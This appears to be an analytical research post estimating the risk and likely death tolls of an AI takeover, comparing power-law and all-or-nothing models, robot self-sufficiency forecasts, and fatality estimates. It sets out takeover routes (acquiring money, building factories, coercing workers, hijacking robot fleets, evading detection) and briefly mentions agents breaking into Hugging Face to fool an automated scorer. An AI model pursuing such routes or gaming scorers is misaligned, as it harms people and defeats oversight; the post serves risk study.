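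Expert estimates of catastrophic risk are much higher for AI than for natural hazards. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century at one in ten. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh treats such figures as subjective judgements with little evidence behind them. The forecasts show that many specialists don't consider the physical limits decisive, but they don't measure the limits themselves.

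### Limits that production could lift

Some limits reflect only what people have chosen to build. The world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from more than 70,000 at the peak of the Cold War. A commenter on the post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* agrees that current arsenals could hardly kill everyone, but argues that a richer world could afford far larger ones. The commenter estimates that each additional intercontinental missile and its warhead would cost $50–100 million. At that price, $700 billion, roughly a year of US military spending when the comment appeared, would buy 7,000 to 14,000.

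A capable AI might use each success to remove the next limit. It could earn or steal money, pay people to build factories and robots, and eventually replace the people with the robots. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI would not have to kill nearly everyone before taking control. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, to surrender. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to do anything else.

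The Dutch, however, faced a large army that had already invaded, and most of them could expect to live if they surrendered. People who expected to die either way would have less reason to surrender. RAND chose to study extinction, so the Observatory's point about control concerns a different outcome. That point still weakens RAND's argument about secrecy and speed, because an AI that already ruled would need neither.

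People might also remove the limits. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI is involved in the death of all or almost all humans. One category covers deaths that nobody intended. The others are divided by who intended to kill at least some people: states, other institutions such as companies, individuals, or the AI itself.

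In the scenario about states, governments programme fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a boundary, and small clashes escalate into a global war. In the scenario about institutions, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a pathogen after vaccinating its staff. In both scenarios, people had already built the drone fleets or self-sufficient factories for defence or profit, so no AI had to build them in secret.

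In Critch and Tsimerman's unintended scenario, robots gradually become the main producers and consumers, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining humans starve. This scenario challenges RAND's requirement that an AI must aim at extinction to cause it. The requirement is reasonable for weapons, which somebody has to direct at the last survivors. A change to the whole environment could reach isolated communities without anyone looking for them, but it would take far more construction and energy than an attack. Critch and Tsimerman present their scenarios as possibilities and do not estimate how likely they are.

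### When AI could manage without people

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed human workers would also destroy itself. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, therefore proposes watching for a "self-sufficient" AI population, one that could keep making copies of itself if every human died. With today's technology, Cotra writes, robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into chips, and construct the buildings and power stations for more computers, among other things. The AIs would also have to find substitutes whenever a material ran short.

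In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never happening. His median is fifty years.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether software or hardware limits robots. Cotra thinks poor control software, which better AI could fix, holds today's robots back more than their hardware does. Lee points to hands that can't match human touch, short battery life and frequent repairs. He also thinks factories depend on skills that nobody has written down. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that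 companies have a strong incentive to train AI on those skills, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn them by trial and error.

Lee expects that an AI could run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do all the work affordably. He doubts people would put up with this, and thinks it would take tens of millions of them, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough once robots do nearly everything, and an AI might be able to coerce or recruit that many.

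Cotra also allows for a much faster route, in which very intelligent AIs direct laboratory research and invent microscopic self-copying machines. If this is possible, the number of ordinary robots is a poor way to predict the date. Nobody has built such machines, so the route is hard to assess.

### Robots in 2026

Most robots do narrow jobs. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the number of industrial robots in use grew by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million. But many of these machines repeat one task in one place and rely on people to bring them parts and repair them.

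Humanoid robots are more flexible but much rarer, and shipment counts conflict. Counterpoint Research estimates that makers shipped more than 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports an industry official's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the first six months. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports just over half that number for the same period.

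Far fewer humanoid robots do useful work than are installed. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites a robotics founder who estimates that companies installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand were working and customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment. Agility Robotics, which has one of the longest commercial records in the field, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots. Theme parks, shops and public venues accounted for most of the growth in Counterpoint's latest figures. AI does direct some robots at work, though. HumanoidMegaHub reports that Amazon is running a new AI model on 500 of them.

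Production could grow quickly if robots became good enough to replace workers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. This assumes that the robot needs no repairs and works as well as a person, and Lee disputes both assumptions.

Lee thinks replacing human labour would take between 100 million and a billion robots. If makers build 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, the total will pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040. Even on this optimistic path, replacing human labour would take ten years or more, unless an AI found a way to manage with fewer robots.

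### Time and detection

Each stage in removing these limits gives people time to notice. Suppose an AI must complete three stages, and each month there is a 5% chance that people discover the plan and stop it. The AI has a 16% chance of finishing if each stage takes a year, and a 74% chance if each takes two months. A limit that takes a large construction project to remove is therefore a better safeguard than one an AI can remove quickly on a computer.

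But people who see a robot factory may not recognise it as a threat, because a company that builds robots for profit does much the same things as an AI that wants to replace its workers. Investors and governments may welcome both. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving AI-enabled adversaries. In that case, the slow, visible work of building the robots would be finished before anyone had a reason to object, and only the update would have to stay secret. RAND adds that existing security practices could reduce this risk if companies applied them properly.

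Discovering the danger may not be enough to stop it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants had to respond to a robot insurgency. They prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan made before the crisis began.

### Mass death and extinction

The limits that protect the last survivors do little to protect everyone else. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study that estimates more than 2 billion deaths from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia, mostly from famine after smoke blocks sunlight. Other researchers expect less smoke and milder effects. RAND would not count either war as extinction, but 5 billion deaths would be about 61% of the world's population, compared with 19% for the worst war in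 Cirillo and Taleb's data.

An AI's dependence on people offers similarly limited protection. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of human workers. If an AI needed 50 million, it would have a practical reason to spare only those workers, who make up 0.6% of humanity, and the people who fed and supplied them.

A fitted power law hides the difference between the two ceilings. With the survival exponent of 0.5 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used for chemical and biological terrorism, 19,999 of every 20,000 events that killed at least 99.99% of people would kill everyone. But the last 0.01%, about 800,000 people, would probably be the hardest to reach. Millett and Snyder-Beattie partly allowed for this by assuming that only one in ten attacks that killed more than 5 billion people would cause extinction. A pure power law therefore probably overstates the risk of extinction,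 even if it understates the risk of a billion deaths.

Another limit might keep deaths close to past tolls, depending on the attacker. Nuclear-armed states can already kill far more people than any past war did, so a lack of weapons has not held them back. A shortage of dangerous materials could still limit a small group with AI to attacks about the size of past ones. A misaligned AI would face the same shortage until it controlled laboratories, factories or people who could supply the materials.

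## Whether harm would come in all sizes or be all or nothing

A power law implies many middling disasters for every extreme one. With the survival exponent of about 0.6 found for wars, about three disasters would kill at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone for each one that killed everyone. An AI's attempt to take over the world might not follow this pattern. It could fail early and kill few people, or succeed and leave nobody able to limit the deaths. In that case, forecasters could not estimate the chance of the worst outcome by counting smaller ones.

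### How many people an AI takeover might kill

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power by some means other than making deals with people and honoring those deals. He expects about 50% of people to die on average and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He calls the notes speculative and "pretty low-effort".

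| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds roughly another 25% of humanity to the expected deaths. About half of the expected deaths therefore come from takeovers that leave survivors.

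His largest figure concerns AIs that build so much industry that they boil the oceans or take the Earth apart. He gives an 85% chance that these AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, which could be enough because sparing people would take so few of their resources. But he puts a 20% chance on a slight motive not being enough, for instance because rival AIs were racing each other. That leaves a 68% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He then allows for AIs that care more than slightly or don't want to expand quickly, and arrives at a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people.

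Much of this depends on the unusual idea that some other power, such as an alien civilisation, might reward the AIs for sparing humans. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60% of the motive to this kind of trade and 40% to the AIs caring about people themselves. He also raises the chance of something like extinction through industrial expansion from 15% to 25%. If his other figures stayed the same, the total chance of extinction would be about a third.

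Commenters also disagreed about how many people the takeover itself would kill. One argued that an AI only a little stronger than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so killing nearly everyone would make its plans safer. Greenblatt replied that human coups usually kill few people, even in countries whose wealth comes from minerals and whose rulers need few citizens. Mass killing could also provoke a stronger response, and killing 90% of people might not help an AI much more than killing 30%.

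The coup comparison shows that a contest can be all or nothing for control even when the death toll is not. But another commenter pointed out that leaders of mineral-rich countries still need foreign buyers, who may impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI that could run its own factories would not have that reason to hold back.

### The case for a sharper split

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, admires Greenblatt's work but expects far fewer outcomes in the middle. His estimates cover the arrival of superintelligent AI whether or not it takes over:

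| Share of humanity killed | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Everyone, or all but a few kept in zoo-like conditions | 29% |

If an AI takes over, Levin expects about 89% of people to die on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. In his table, 78% of the outcomes that kill at least 1% of people kill nearly everyone. If deaths followed a power law with the exponent for wars, that share would be about 6%.

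One of his reasons is that people would fight back. If an AI were boiling the oceans, they would either defeat it or give it a reason to exterminate them. He finds it hard to imagine an AI that would kill billions as a side effect and then tolerate the survivors indefinitely.

He also argues that defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Yet real collapses of this kind have often stopped partway. Paraguay's losses in the 1860s and indigenous Americans' losses after European colonisation would both fall in Levin's middle band if scaled up to all of humanity.

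He uses air crashes to illustrate how narrow the middle is. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of those with any deaths kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill only some passengers. This holds for a plane because everyone on it goes through the same impact. People live on every continent, so an attack on humanity is more like many crashes at different speeds. A change to the whole planet's climate would fit the analogy better than a weapon.

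Finally, Levin doubts that a rogue AI would calculate what it would lose by sparing people as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. He says that when current models defy humans, they have usually slipped into a hallucinatory, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, which doesn't fit that description. An irrational AI might also be less likely to win.

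### The 239% chance

A forum exchange tested whether a high estimate of extinction is compatible with a power law. A commenter named Michael had given a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction. Vasco Grilo, who wrote *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade. He then took an exponent of 1.60, the average from published fits to battle deaths, and calculated the chance that a disaster becomes ten times as large:

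0.1^1.60 = 2.5%

If only 2.5% of disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity go on to kill everyone, a 6% chance of extinction implies about a 240% chance (0.06 / 0.025) that at least a tenth of people die. Grilo called this impossibly high.

The calculation uses the wrong exponent. The published figure of 1.60 is the tail exponent, α, but the calculation needs the survival exponent, α − 1. González-Val (2014), in *War Size Distribution*, provides a check, because he reports the survival exponent for wars directly and always finds it below 1. The correct calculation is

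0.1^0.60 = 25%

and 0.06 / 0.25 gives about 24%. Someone who believes in a 6% chance of extinction and a power law like that for wars should therefore expect a 24% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies within the decade. That is alarming but not absurd.

The division gives an expected number of disasters, which can be greater than one. Even the mistaken exponent would have implied about two or three such disasters in ten years, which is implausible but mathematically possible.

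The corrected figure still conflicts with what Michael believed. He thought a disaster that killed about a tenth of people had only around a 0.1% chance of happening, because he expected superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or nobody. His figures make extinction about 60 times as likely as a disaster of that size, whereas under the power law the smaller disaster is three times as likely as extinction.

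### When a power law should apply

Michael argued that power laws often describe a mixture of many kinds of event and need not describe the effects of one new technology. Random growth is another common explanation for power laws. In *War size distribution*, González-Val (2015) finds that if deaths in wars grow by random proportions, war sizes could follow either a power law or a log-normal, and he cannot reject the log-normal for the data on wars.

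A war that grows step by step must pass through intermediate sizes, and it may stop at any of them. Suppose that 1,000 conflicts each kill 0.01% of humanity, and that each has a 25% chance of growing tenfold, with the same chance at every later step. The resulting sizes roughly follow the power law for wars. Suppose instead that defences collapse once 1% of people have died, after which each further step has a 90% chance of happening.

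| Share of humanity killed | Conflicts that get that far, constant chance | Conflicts that get that far, collapse after 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 250 | 250 |
| 1% | 63 | 63 |
| 10% | 16 | 56 |
| 100% | 4 | 51 |

With a constant chance, 59 conflicts stop between 1% and 100%, and 4 kill everyone. With a collapse, 12 stop in between and 51 kill everyone. The two columns are identical up to 1%, so a forecaster could not work out which one is right from any amount of data on smaller conflicts.

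The curve could also steepen at the largest sizes. Grilo found that the tail of annual conflict deaths since 1400 falls much faster above about 0.1% of the world population. When he fitted a power law to only the 32 deadliest years, he estimated the annual chance of extinction at about 9 in a trillion. He acknowledges that there might be "dragon kings", extreme events that are more common than the rest of the curve suggests, but says an even steeper fall is also possible. His data cover wars between humans, so they are little evidence of whether defences would collapse against a capable AI.

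### What forecasters expect

Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, seem to expect AI disasters to be more all or nothing than other kinds. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives the site's forecasts from September 2023. They put the chance by 2100 of an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of people within five years at 6.16%, and the chance of one that goes on to kill at least 95% within 25 years at 3.39%. By these forecasts, more than half of AI catastrophes would be near-total. The table compares this with other forecasts and with the exponents for past disasters.

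| Basis | Chance that a disaster killing 10% of people kills at least 95% |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, nuclear war | 2% |
| Power law for terrorist attacks | 4% |
| Metaculus, biotechnology | 5% |
| Power law for large catastrophes since 1500 | 11% |
| Power law for wars | 26% |
| Metaculus, AI | 55% |
| Michael's estimates for AI | 98% |

The forecast for AI has varied widely. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a question, written by Tamay, on whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. The forecast was 68% when 226 people had answered, but 30% when 309 had. The lower figure is close to what the power law for wars would predict. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a median of 50% at another time, with a quarter of forecasters below 15% and a quarter above 87.5%.

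These forecasters can't collect points for correctly predicting extinction, so the site's figures may be too low for the worst outcomes. For smaller disasters, forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance of at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage.

### Combining the two patterns

A forecaster can use a mixture model to combine different patterns for different kinds of harm. People who use AI to fight wars or carry out attacks might cause disasters of all sizes, while the harm from a takeover by a misaligned AI might be close to all or nothing.

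For ordinary disasters, *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* supplies a rate of 2% a year for events that kill at least 1% of humanity, with events ten times as large a tenth as frequent. Let q be the annual chance of an additional event that kills about 95% of people. For any share x between 1% and 95%, the chance that at least that share dies in a year is then roughly

0.02 × (0.01 / x) + q

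Suppose that q is 0.1%:

| Share of humanity killed | Historical tail alone | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 2% | 2.1% |
| At least 10% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| At least 95% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

The added term barely changes the expected frequency of disasters that kill 1% of the population, but it makes a disaster that kills nearly everyone almost six times as likely. It also nearly doubles the expected number of deaths. A forecaster who is right about nearly every disaster in the record could therefore still badly underestimate the total risk.

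The term for a takeover could cover a range of death tolls instead of a single spike near 95%. Greenblatt's estimates would spread much of it over smaller death tolls, while Levin's would put nearly all of it at the top. For a given chance of takeover, their expected death tolls differ by less than a factor of two. The chance of takeover is far less certain, so it affects the forecast more than the shape of this term does.

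In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo fitted many types of curve to war deaths. Across the 100 that fitted best, the median annual chance of extinction was about 6 in 100 trillion, but the mean was 0.13%. Greenblatt disagreed with Grilo in the comments, arguing for something close to the mean when the data can't show which curve is right. If there is a 10% chance that a curve with a 1% risk is correct, that alone adds 0.1% to the overall risk.

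Grilo objected that a single extreme curve can then dominate the average. In his data, adding a 34th curve to the best 33 raised the mean from about 1 in 10 trillion to 6 in a million. Greenblatt's arithmetic is right if each curve deserves equal weight, but some clearly don't. In Grilo's later study, one curve in twenty implied an annual extinction risk of about 5% or more, and at that rate humanity would almost certainly not have survived from 1400 to 2000. Similarly, the mixture is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing its value of q.

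### What a quiet decade would show

If harm from AI comes in all sizes, mid-sized disasters should happen before an extreme one. If the chance of extinction is 6% per decade and harm follows the power law for wars, there should be an average of 0.9 disasters a decade that kill at least 1% of people but not everyone.

If harm comes in all sizes, the chance of a quiet decade, one without any such event, is then e^−1, or 37%. If harm from AI is instead all or nothing, and the chance of the extreme event in any one decade is small, a quiet decade is almost certain. One quiet decade favours all or nothing over all sizes by 1 / 0.37, or about 2.7 to 1, and three would favour it by about 20 to 1.

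But a quiet decade is also almost certain if AI poses no danger. Suppose someone starts with an 80% belief that it is harmless and divides the rest equally:

| View of AI | Probability before | Chance of a quiet decade | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in all sizes | 10% | 37% | 4% |
| All or nothing | 10% | 100% | 11% |
| No danger | 80% | 100% | 85% |

After a quiet decade, the probability that AI is dangerous falls from 20% to 15%, even though the all-or-nothing view becomes slightly more likely. The quiet decade should therefore reassure people somewhat about the total risk, but also lead them to expect less warning if AI is dangerous. It cannot help them decide between the all-or-nothing view and the view that AI is not dangerous.

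AI must also have been capable of causing a mid-sized disaster during the decade. METR attributed the low risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models mainly to their limited capabilities, so the absence of mass deaths up to then is weak evidence for any of the three views.

### Evidence for the added term

Grilo's main reply to such forecasts is that "extraordinary evidence would be required" to raise the risk so far above the historical tail. Anyone can add a term to a forecast for an event that has never happened. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that governments don't worry much about extinction by alien invasion, although no record of past invasions rules it out.

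Errors in the estimates could make the problem worse. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) applies the optimizer's curse to lists of risks, where it favours the most uncertain ones. This is a good reason to reduce a high estimate of q, but how much to reduce it depends on the size of the errors, which nobody has measured for AI.

A commenter on Grilo's study of war used asteroids to show how other evidence can override a record of deaths. Asteroids have killed so few people in the past 200 years that a curve fitted to those deaths would make an impact that killed a billion people look almost impossible. Craters and asteroid orbits are better evidence because they show how often large impacts happen, whether or not anyone died. Grilo replied that a physical model also puts the annual chance of extinction from asteroids and comets at only about 2 in 100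 trillion. That supports his low estimate for extinction, but the commenter was asking about a billion deaths.

The equivalent for AI would be evidence about each step between today's systems and a near-total disaster. Researchers could study whether models try to escape human control when they believe they would succeed, whether factories could keep running without people, and whether contests between AI systems and defenders tend to have sudden thresholds. AISI's hardest network test is slight evidence of such a threshold, because OpenAI's models went from never succeeding to succeeding in every completed run from one generation to the next. But no defenders were active in that test, so the result shows a sudden gain in the models' ability more than a sudden failure of defenses.

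Grilo thinks past extinctions of species are the best comparison for advanced AI, and accepts that advanced AI is much riskier than machines such as cars. He still prefers the record of wars and terrorism for judging whether an AI war or attack could cause human extinction. His low figures for war are therefore not an estimate of the chance that AIs would displace humans as humans displaced other species.

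Evidence of this kind could also lower q. If models that were clearly able to seize power had many realistic opportunities and never tried, that would be stronger evidence against a takeover than years of harmless behaviour by weaker models.
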